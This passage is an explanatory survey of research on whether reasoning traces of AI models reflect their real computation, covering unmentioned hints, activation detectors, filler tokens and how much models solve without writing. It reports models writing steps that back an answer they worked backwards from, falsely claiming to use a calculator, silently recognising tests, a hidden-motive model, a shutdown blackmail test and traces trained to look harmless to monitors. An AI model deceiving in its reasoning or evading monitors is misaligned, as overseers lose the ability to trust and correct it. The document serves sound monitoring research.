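An unmentioned hint can still affect the steps in a trace. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a harder calculation with a proposed answer and asked it to double-check. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the written steps supported the proposed answer, but the activations showed that the model had worked backwards from it. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the proposed answer is 4, the model would write 0.8 as the previous result, whatever the real calculation gives. Without a proposed answer, the model guessed but wrote that it had used a calculator.

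In longer traces, a hint can have a more gradual effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues took traces that had followed a hint without mentioning it, removed the hint from the question, and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of each trace. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it reached the hinted answer. The hint had therefore influenced the text in many small ways, perhaps by affecting which facts the model recalled or which doubts it pursued, so a reader might not find any single dishonest sentence.

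Zaman and Srivastava, who consider some of these traces incomplete rather than unfaithful, tested whether the same model might mention the hint on another attempt. They generated 128 responses per question with three small models that have no reasoning training. From the responses that followed the hint, they estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − (ways to choose k responses that all omit the hint ÷ ways to choose any k responses)

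With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the answer.

The increase for Gemma is less informative than it looks. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its responses will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but someone who reads a single trace will usually see no mention.

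### When using the hint takes reasoning

A model can use most of these hints in one step, by adopting the suggested answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought that such simple hints made traces look less useful than they are. In August 2025 it gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that use.

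This fits the argument that hard problems force a model to write down intermediate results. A note such as "the answer is C" can influence the answer without appearing in the trace. If the note instead gives a long calculation whose result identifies the right option, a model that cannot do the calculation in its activations has to write out the steps, which reveals that it used the note. The high rate at which models disclose equations in *Unspoken Hints* is consistent with this.

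METR's result is encouraging for detecting complicated schemes, but it provides little evidence about simple influences, such as a user's political views or a professor's opinion, which can change an answer without any calculation. METR's standard is also easier to meet than disclosure, because the monitor only has to recognise that the model used the clue, even if the trace doesn't state this.

### Detecting unfaithful traces from activations

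An influence that the text omits might still be detectable in the activations. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a detector based on the Jacobian lens, the tool that showed "fight" before the end of a couplet. They ran each finished trace through a small model, divided it into five parts, and used the lens to see which words the activations favoured in each layer and part. They compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question to find words that distinguish the two, then trained a classifier on how strongly the activations matched these words and how the match changed through the trace. In faithful traces, words related to the task stayed prominent, and words related to checking became more prominent towards the end.

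They measured the results with balanced accuracy, because some of the test sets contain many more traces of one kind than the other:

balanced accuracy = (share of faithful traces identified + share of unfaithful traces identified) ÷ 2

Averaged over five test sets, the detector scored 0.749 with activations from a Qwen3 model and 0.737 with those from a Llama 3.1 model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best alternative for each model scored 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. On biomedical questions, the detector scored only 0.641 with the Qwen3 model and 0.621 with the Llama model.

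The detector may have outperformed judges that read the text partly because those judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one test set, a trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged a hint, which a stronger model could probably have judged by reading the trace. The detector's activations came from two small models as they read finished traces, many of which other models had written. In those cases, the activations could not directly show what the original model had computed but left out of its trace.

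## Whether the content of the written steps matters

A trace can omit any mention of a hint and still contain a full set of working steps. The previous experiments looked for omissions, but it is also unclear how much the answer depends on the steps that are written. Kambhampati's group holds that the steps can help without meaning what they seem to mean. Researchers can test this by giving models the wrong steps, replacing the steps with dots, or removing steps.

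### Traces from the wrong problem

Programs can't reliably check reasoning in ordinary English, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes. Their models, with about 380 million parameters, had to write a list of moves through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the most promising cell next, the one with the lowest value of

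f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach cell n, and h(n) is the number that would still be needed if there were no walls. Each entry in a trace records A* adding a cell to its list of candidates or finishing with one. A program can therefore replay the trace and catch any illegal entry, such as a step into a wall.

One model was trained on 500,000 mazes with their solutions and correct traces. Another was trained on the same mazes and solutions, but with the traces swapped so that each described a search through a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, the first model solved 79.9% and the second 83.3%, while a model trained without traces solved 10.0%. On a second type of maze, which can contain loops, the first model solved 56.2% and the second 89.1%.

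The model trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for the maze it was solving, so it can't have found the path by following its traces. They may have helped by giving the model more forward passes to work on the problem. When the researchers swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training traces, regardless of its meaning.

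*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Kambhampati co-wrote, reports different results. It used iGSM, a set of artificial grade-school word problems. In one problem, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea (a part of the gut), and the model must work out how many organs the marsh contains. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The researchers trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and varied only the traces.

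| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 | Accuracy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Puduppully and colleagues point out that the swapped model still answers 82% of familiar problems. But the model with no traces did better, so the swapped traces didn't help here. Most of the swapped model's right answers were to short problems. On problems with 20 operations, it did about as well as a program that always answers zero, which is right about 15% of the time. The scrambled traces kept all their names and numbers, and their later sentences stayed intact. Their success therefore shows that a model can tolerate some disorder, but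 not that the content is irrelevant.

The results may conflict because the tasks differ. An iGSM answer is a single number at the end of a chain of dependent steps. A maze solution is a long list of moves, so the model can keep working on the maze while it writes the answer.

All these models were small and learned one artificial task from scratch. A large model is first trained on human text, where the steps of a solution usually concern the problem, so it may rely on the content of its traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the mazes, with largely similar results. They caution that this test is harder to interpret because Qwen3's earlier training is unknown.

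### What dots can replace

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) found that a four-layer model trained on a puzzle called 3SUM was more accurate after a row of dots, which has no content, than when it answered immediately. In 3SUM, the model is given a list of short codes and must say whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. With 12 codes in the list, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to chance, and 100% of the time after the dots.

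The dots help because the network computes activations at each of them. One dot can hold the sum of the first and second codes, the next dot the sum of the first and third, and so on. The model can then check all the sums at once at the last token. This works only if no sum depends on another. A dot does not return any result to the first layer, so filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel without allowing a longer chain of steps.

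The small model needed special training to use the dots, on a mixture of dots and written solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs. When it trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%. It also failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs when the written solutions had later steps that depended on earlier ones. The commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens on common tests.

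Some large models now benefit from filler text without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, or a plain sequence of numbers or letters, between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model that the researchers prevented from reasoning in words, went from 31% to 46%. But on sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%.

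The researchers used the logit lens to read the two atomic numbers from the activations at the dots, and then their sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing. To test whether the model used this information, they moved the stored activations at the dots from one equation problem to another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, although the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6%.

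The model seems to use dots and written steps differently. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more tokens. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. The fact that dots help on some tasks is therefore weak evidence that they could replace the words in an ordinary trace.

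Extra tokens do not always help. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count identical items in a row. In 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. Some of the wrong answers were round numbers that did not depend on the true count, which Dai and Fan call guesses. They argue that a running total is useful only if the model can tie it to a place in the input, and identical items offer no such place. Three models did much better on tasks such as following a chain of links, where each intermediate value has a name they can write down and find again.

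### Right answers after invalid steps

If a model got its answers by carrying out the written steps, right answers should usually follow valid traces. In the maze study, 97.7% of right answers had a valid trace on familiar mazes without loops, compared with 81.1% on mazes with loops. In a separate test with less training data, the share was 51.8% on the hardest mazes. Reinforcement learning on mazes with loops raised accuracy from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of right answers with valid traces from 81% to 43%. On mazes without loops, the same training left that share at about 98%.

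Puduppully and colleagues found a similar decline with difficulty in models trained only on correct traces. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of right answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. About half the invalid traces in the last group had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantity from the problem in one of the steps.

However, these checks are strict. One illegal entry invalidates an entire maze trace, which can be thousands of tokens long. In the manatee problem, a step that uses the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands is invalid, even though both are 21 and the result is the same. A model can make such a mistake and still depend on the rest of its trace.

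*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 24 of 237 traces had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in a line of thought that the model was only exploring or later repaired. Seven had errors in side claims, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for the answer.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that short traces do not establish planning. Models trained on iGSM usually write only the steps a question needs, which earlier researchers took as evidence of planning. But the training traces also contained only necessary steps, and every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a quantity in the middle, the share of right answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations,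 and from 1.3% to 9.6% on wider problems. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. Still, over 90% of the right answers to the changed questions had no unnecessary steps, so the models usually did select the steps they needed.

### Altering and removing single steps

The best-known estimate of how many steps matter comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They slightly change the numbers in one step, make the model answer immediately, and measure how much its confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well:

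score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

A score of 0.005 means that changing the step moved the model's confidence by half a percentage point on average. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored no higher than that, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Quanta Magazine quotes one of the researchers, Weiyan Shi, warning that traces "may not be linked to the final output".

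The same study also shows that some steps matter a great deal. Accuracy remained mostly intact when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. The scores may be too low for plans, as in other tests that force an immediate answer instead of resampling.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the written reasoning at a time and asking for the answer again. They also showed the models each sentence alone.

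necessity = sentences whose removal changes the answer ÷ all sentences

sufficiency = sentences that give the same answer on their own ÷ all sentences

On grade-school mathematics, necessity was 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write "decorative" reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter to the answer.

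The method doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The question stays in the prompt in every test, so the model can solve an easy problem again whichever sentence is missing. For commercial models that hide their raw traces, the deleted sentences come from the visible response. Some of the results also look like technical failures. When o4-mini judged whether a review was positive or negative, a single sentence was sufficient only 1.6% of the time, although the review was in the prompt and a guess would be right about half the time. A rate that low suggests many replies were missing or unreadable, which would also inflate the model's necessity score.

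### Steps that back each other up

Deleting one sentence at a time has a further flaw, which would remain even if every reply were readable. Suppose that a model can't multiply 47 by 36 without writing anything down, and that its trace contains two calculations:

> 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, so the total is 1,692. Another way is 50 × 36 = 1,800, minus 3 × 36 = 108, which also gives 1,692.

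| What the model can read | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1,692 |
| Only the first | 1,692 |
| Only the second | 1,692 |
| Neither | Wrong |

Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so necessity is 0 ÷ 2, or zero. The test would class both sentences as decorative, although the model needs at least one of them to get the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty consider this objection and argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which they call implausible. But 1/k is only an upper limit, so necessity can be low even when k is small. The example has two routes and a necessity of zero, because the model still reaches the answer as long as one route is left.

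Zhao and colleagues' score handles this case better. It credits the first calculation because the model must answer before seeing the second. It credits the second if the model can still reach 1,692 from it after the researchers change the numbers in the first. Zhao and colleagues also removed half the steps at once, which is a stronger test than deleting single sentences because it can remove a step together with its backup. This test showed that the models could do without much of what they wrote, as long as the steps that mattered most were kept.

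## How much models work out without writing it down

Zhao and colleagues found that models could often do without half of their written steps, but the models could still read the other half. A harder test is to make the model answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model must write out its reasoning when a task has enough serial steps, so it should fail such tasks if it cannot write. Their argument does not establish how many steps are enough, and the newest models can do more without writing than researchers had expected.

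### Reasoning inside the network

Someone working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 on paper would write 21, then 42, then 49. A model that has to answer immediately could still work in that order if one layer produces 21, a later layer doubles it and a third adds 7. Each step uses up some of the layers. Since the model might instead recall the answer, researchers have to look for the intermediate results in its activations.

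The Jacobian lens, which showed "fight" before the end of a couplet, can reveal intermediate results that correspond to single words. In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model wrote the numbers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified a protein's function from its sequence.

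In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers suppressed all of these representations at once to test whether the model uses them. The model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Because so many abilities survived, the suppression probably didn't just break the network. But complex reasoning may be easier to disrupt than fluent writing, whatever part of the activations someone removes.

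Only a few of these words are strongly active at a time. If complex silent reasoning depends on them, it may be limited by how many results the model can keep in use as well as by the number of layers. Writing eases both limits because the model can record any number of results and read them later.

Unwritten conclusions can also affect what a model does. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways it had not before. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on a conclusion it could reach without writing it down.

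### Translating activations into sentences

The lens produces lists of single words, and researchers have to guess how the words are related. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which showed Claude planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", produce whole sentences instead. One copy of the model, V, describes an activation h in words, and another, R, rebuilds h from the description alone:

rebuilt activation = R(V(h))

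Training rewards V and R when the rebuilt activation is similar to the original. If a description leaves out something important, R cannot restore it, so V has to learn to include it. Anthropic reports that the descriptions became more informative as training progressed.

Anthropic used this method to look for suspicions that Claude had not written down. In a test of whether Claude would delete important files or do other damage while writing code, the descriptions indicated that it suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. On SWE-bench Verified, a common set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data, it was below 1%.

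In another experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who could use the descriptions identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data that caused it. Without the descriptions, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

The descriptions may be false, because training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately, and a false sentence can help with that if R has learned to interpret it in the right way. Some descriptions contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Researchers can catch these errors by checking the text, but they have no comparable way to check descriptions of the model's reasoning.

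V is also a language model, and it may add its own interpretation. One of Anthropic's tests gave Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, and a description of Claude's activations said that the scenario felt constructed. The activations may have held only the details of an implausible story, from which V inferred that the scenario was constructed. The low rate in real conversations shows that the descriptions distinguish tests from ordinary use, but tests differ from ordinary conversations in many ways, and V could be responding to those differences.

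Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them. V also writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so describing every token of a long trace would take too much compute.

### How long a problem a model can solve silently

Researchers can measure the combined effect of all this silent work by testing models without a trace. They often express the result as a time horizon, the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time, where length means how long a person would need. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths, which can be written as:

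P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon, and s determines how quickly the probability of success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

The researchers gave Astra 37 sets of tasks and told it to start its reply with the final answer, without planning or checking. They confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. In 31 of the sets, the answer was a single token. The other six required longer answers, such as programs, where a model can use the earlier parts of its answer to work out the later ones. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, but its gains were uneven.

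| Task, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
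| KenKen, a puzzle that combines Sudoku with arithmetic | 3% | 15% |

The look-up result is most relevant to the necessity argument, because each look-up determines the next one. Astra made no mistakes even with chains of ten. However, a network can shorten such a chain. If A leads to B and B leads to C, it can link A directly to C, and it can do the same for all the other pairs of links at the same time. Each round doubles the distance a link covers, so four rounds are enough for ten look-ups. Repeated squaring, the earlier example for the necessity argument, has no known shortcut of this kind.

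The horizon is hard to estimate because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the sets. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with single-token answers gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the range of uncertainty starts at 13 minutes and extends far beyond the longest tasks. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary task sets, ranging from 2 to 96 hours in length, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead dropped the sets on which Astra's scores hardly varied, they got 9 minutes. They believe the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Their estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

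One reader objected that the imaginary failures were an assumption that had changed the result. The researchers answered that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, such as Sudoku and KenKen, so it would surely fail on some tasks that take people days. The estimate for Astra ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on how many sets they added and how long the tasks were. The range for GPT-5.5 is from under a minute to about an hour, which overlaps with Astra's.

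The task-by-task scores are therefore better evidence of the improvement than the two horizons. Their one weakness is that Astra received a different instruction than earlier models did, which helped get it to answer immediately. The researchers doubt that this affects their conclusions.

A horizon of this length also does not mean that Astra is reliable on tasks that long. With the imaginary sets included, its chance of success falls to 80% on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half.

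The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, got a similar result using only mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

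This improvement came sooner than expected. *Think Fast*, an earlier study by the researchers who estimated Astra's horizon, used data up to April 2026 to forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would be 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The researchers tested Astra in September 2026, and their probable range for its horizon already includes 30 minutes.

However, the time a person needs for a problem is a poor measure of how many serial steps it takes. A person who spends 40 minutes on a problem may try a dozen approaches one after another, while a network can try many at once in the same layers. These results are compatible with the necessity argument, but they make it less useful in practice, because a problem can be long and difficult for a person without requiring a model to write out its reasoning.

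Results with filler text are some evidence that parallel computation accounts for part of Astra's performance. When the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. Like the dots in the previous section, the filler allows more parallel computation but not a longer chain of steps. On one set of strategy questions, however, adding just ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

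Readers of the estimate disagreed about how worrying it is. One pointed out that a person can form a harmful intention in far less than 15 minutes, and that a model doing a long task could think silently many times. Another thought 15 minutes to an hour was too short for ambitious long-term planning, provided AI companies monitor their models competently. Repeated silent thinking is also limited because a result from the model's last layers can return to its first layers only through what the model writes.

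### What improves silent reasoning

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied which parts of a model's development affect its ability to reason without a trace. One factor is how well the model predicts ordinary text before it has any reasoning training. Researchers measure this by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(the actual next token))

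A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence, found a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and called on the leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to silent time horizons in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

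Better prediction may require more unwritten reasoning, because much human text gives a result without the working, like the answers at the back of a textbook. To predict such a result, a network has to recall it or work it out before writing it. But larger networks usually have both lower perplexity and more layers, so the correlation alone does not show how much of the improvement in unwritten reasoning comes from better prediction. If the two do go together, developers will find the trend hard to avoid, because the first stage of training is meant to improve prediction.

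Some architectural changes also improved silent reasoning in the OpenAI study. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text affected a different ability, which is controlling the form of the written reasoning on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found this ability to be low in March 2026, but such training can increase it.

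Pachocki and colleagues treat both abilities as imperfect indicators of monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when allowed to. They still expect reasoning traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

OpenAI's earlier results were more reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that most leading models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and that reinforcement learning had not materially changed this. The two studies are compatible because the earlier one tested how well monitors detected particular properties of a model's behaviour, while the later one measured abilities that could make monitoring harder.

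AISI's tests support the more pessimistic view. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

### The dispute over Astra

The argument about Astra began in early September 2026, when The Information reported on the technique behind the model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, responded that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line. In *Red Alert* (2026), he pointed out that better monitoring might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and warned that the new technique could make such monitoring difficult or impossible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without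 showing its work*, reported that safety researchers also thought Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

Raschka and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki doubted that the repeated layers were the cause. But Pachocki still warned against companies racing towards models that nobody can monitor.

OpenAI has settled part of the dispute by acknowledging, in the model card for Astra, a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's trace can be monitored, as The Stack reported. Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI and had been a lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, was "deeply worried" by the trend because the company had no good substitute for monitoring traces.

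The model card is also more direct evidence of what Astra does when it is free to write, because the tests without a trace measure only what it can do silently. The card reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so its traces are not harder to monitor just because they are shorter.

The cause of Astra's improvement is still uncertain. Extra passes through the layers would help most with serial tasks, and Astra improved greatly on several of those, including the chains of look-ups. But better prediction of text could have a similar effect, and Pachocki and colleagues found that both pretraining and architecture can improve silent reasoning. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 cannot show which was responsible, because the models may differ in both. The clearest test would be to train two models the same way on the same text, one with repeated layers and one without.

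### Training for more informative traces

Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and two colleagues tried to reverse the decline by adding another stage of training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they reward a model when its trace is informative about its own output. They use mutual information, the quantity that earlier researchers used to measure planning horizons, which can also be written as a reduction in uncertainty:

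information = H(output) − H(output | trace)

H(output) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, and H(output | trace) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe response, so the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If reading the trace always lets the reader predict the response with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the trace provides about 0.53 bits of information about the response.

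The reward requires no labelled examples of bad behaviour and no monitor. Avoiding a monitor matters because a model trained to satisfy one may learn to write traces that look harmless to that monitor while behaving as before.

The researchers tested their method on three models whose traces had become less useful: one had learned to write compressed traces, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. The method improved monitoring in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the training helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses, made the traces more consistent with the outputs, and made the answers depend more on the traces.

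A trace can be informative about the output and still omit what caused it. In the earlier coat example, the trace never mentions the colleague's figure. Rewarding traces for being informative about the output would do little to correct this, although it should help a monitor that only needs to know whether the output will be harmful.

Training of this kind would also have to work in models that can do most of a task without writing anything down. The reward might lead such a model to write out its reasoning, but the text could then describe a computation that does not depend on it. The tested models came to depend more on the trace, which is evidence against this in their case. The same result would be more convincing in a model with Astra's abilities, on problems it can already solve without writing.

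Training a model's words can change its silent reasoning too. In *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, which it had not been trained on. The lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in these conversations, and when the researchers removed the new representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

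## How human planning and self-report compare

Much of the vocabulary for reasoning models, including "plan", "subgoal" and "backtracking", comes from research on how people solve problems. Psychologists faced a similar difficulty because they could observe people's choices and record what they said, but could not observe the process behind either. Researchers can use those psychology experiments to check where a reasoning trace resembles human planning and where it only contains the same words.

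### Goals, subgoals and habits

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described behaviour as a set of nested loops. A person hammering a nail checks whether the nail is flush with the wood, strikes it if not, and checks again. Each strike contains smaller loops, such as lifting the hammer and bringing it down.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first problem-solving programs, described how people choose the next step by means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present situation with the goal and looks for an action that reduces the difference. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. For example, someone hanging a heavy picture needs a hole in the wall, and if the drill's battery is flat, charging it becomes a subgoal. Newell and Simon developed these ideas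 partly from recordings of people talking while they solved puzzles.

People can also reach a goal without planning, by repeating what worked before. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used a two-step game to distinguish this from planning. The player first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. There the player makes another choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so players have to keep learning.

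The rare transitions are the informative ones. Suppose a player picks symbol A, lands on the screen that usually follows B, and wins. Habit favours picking A again, because A ended in a win. A player who uses knowledge of how the game works should switch to B, which leads to the winning screen more often. Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each, and their choices showed both tendencies. Daw and colleagues described the value of each symbol to a player as a mixture:

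value = w × value from planning + (1 − w) × value from habit

The median w was 0.39, so the typical player relied somewhat more on past rewards than on planning.

This test separates planning from habit better than most text can, because the two predict opposite choices. A couplet, for example, can look the same whether or not the model planned it. The block puzzles that Kambhampati's group disguised with new names come closer to this kind of test. People both plan and rely on habit within a single game, so asking whether a model plans or retrieves may be a false choice.

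### What people leave out of a plan

A plan of eight moves with two options at each move has 256 possible versions. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) studied how people avoid considering them all. Participants moved between six boxes on a screen, gaining or losing money with each move, and had to find the best sequence of two to eight moves. Some moves brought a large loss, but for some participants the best sequence included one of these moves because it led to an even larger reward.

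The researchers assumed that a person evaluating a route in their head may stop at any move, with probability γ, and ignore everything after it:

value of a move = immediate gain or loss + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

Suppose a move loses 70 and the best continuation gains 140. A full evaluation gives +70. If γ is 0.8, the move seems to be worth −70 + 0.2 × 140 = −42, so the person avoids it.

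Participants were especially likely to stop evaluating a branch at a large loss, even when this cost them money. They accepted an early loss when only a few moves remained, but often missed the same opportunity deeper in a longer sequence. Dislike of losses alone could not explain this pattern. A model that always searched to the end predicted 77% of choices, compared with 91% for a model that was especially likely to stop at large losses and also favored boxes that had usually paid well.

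People use other shortcuts too. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* studied *k-in-a-row* games, which are won by lining up a set number of pieces, and found that players concentrate on winning sequences that their own last move made possible. This shortcut makes them overlook their opponent's winning moves, but it worked better than other strategies in the endgames studied.

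Pruning shortens the search through a problem, and people can also simplify the problem itself. Classic theories assumed that a chess player, for example, has the whole board in mind and saves effort only by considering fewer moves. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people choose which parts of the problem to represent at all. For a maze, they scored each simplified version as follows:

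value of the simplified maze = how well its plan works in the real maze − number of obstacles included

In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles the formula predicted they would include. Later mazes had important obstacles far from the best path, and people tended to remember these too, so nearness to the path does not explain the result. Memory is an indirect measure of what someone used to plan, but the formula explained people's memories better than any of the ten alternatives tested, including visual cues.

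But working out which obstacles matter seems to require solving the maze first. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people begin by representing very little of the problem and add to it as they go. They imagine the next few steps, look where those steps lead, and take in an object only when it is about to matter. A computer model that worked this way made good predictions while representing only a few of the objects. If people do the same, they start without a complete plan. Evidence from probes suggests that reasoning models also start without one on problems they cannot solve in one pass.

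### How far ahead people look

Estimates of human planning depth come mostly from games. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a larger version of tic-tac-toe, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. For each player, they adjusted a search program until it made similar moves. They measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play that the adjusted program found.

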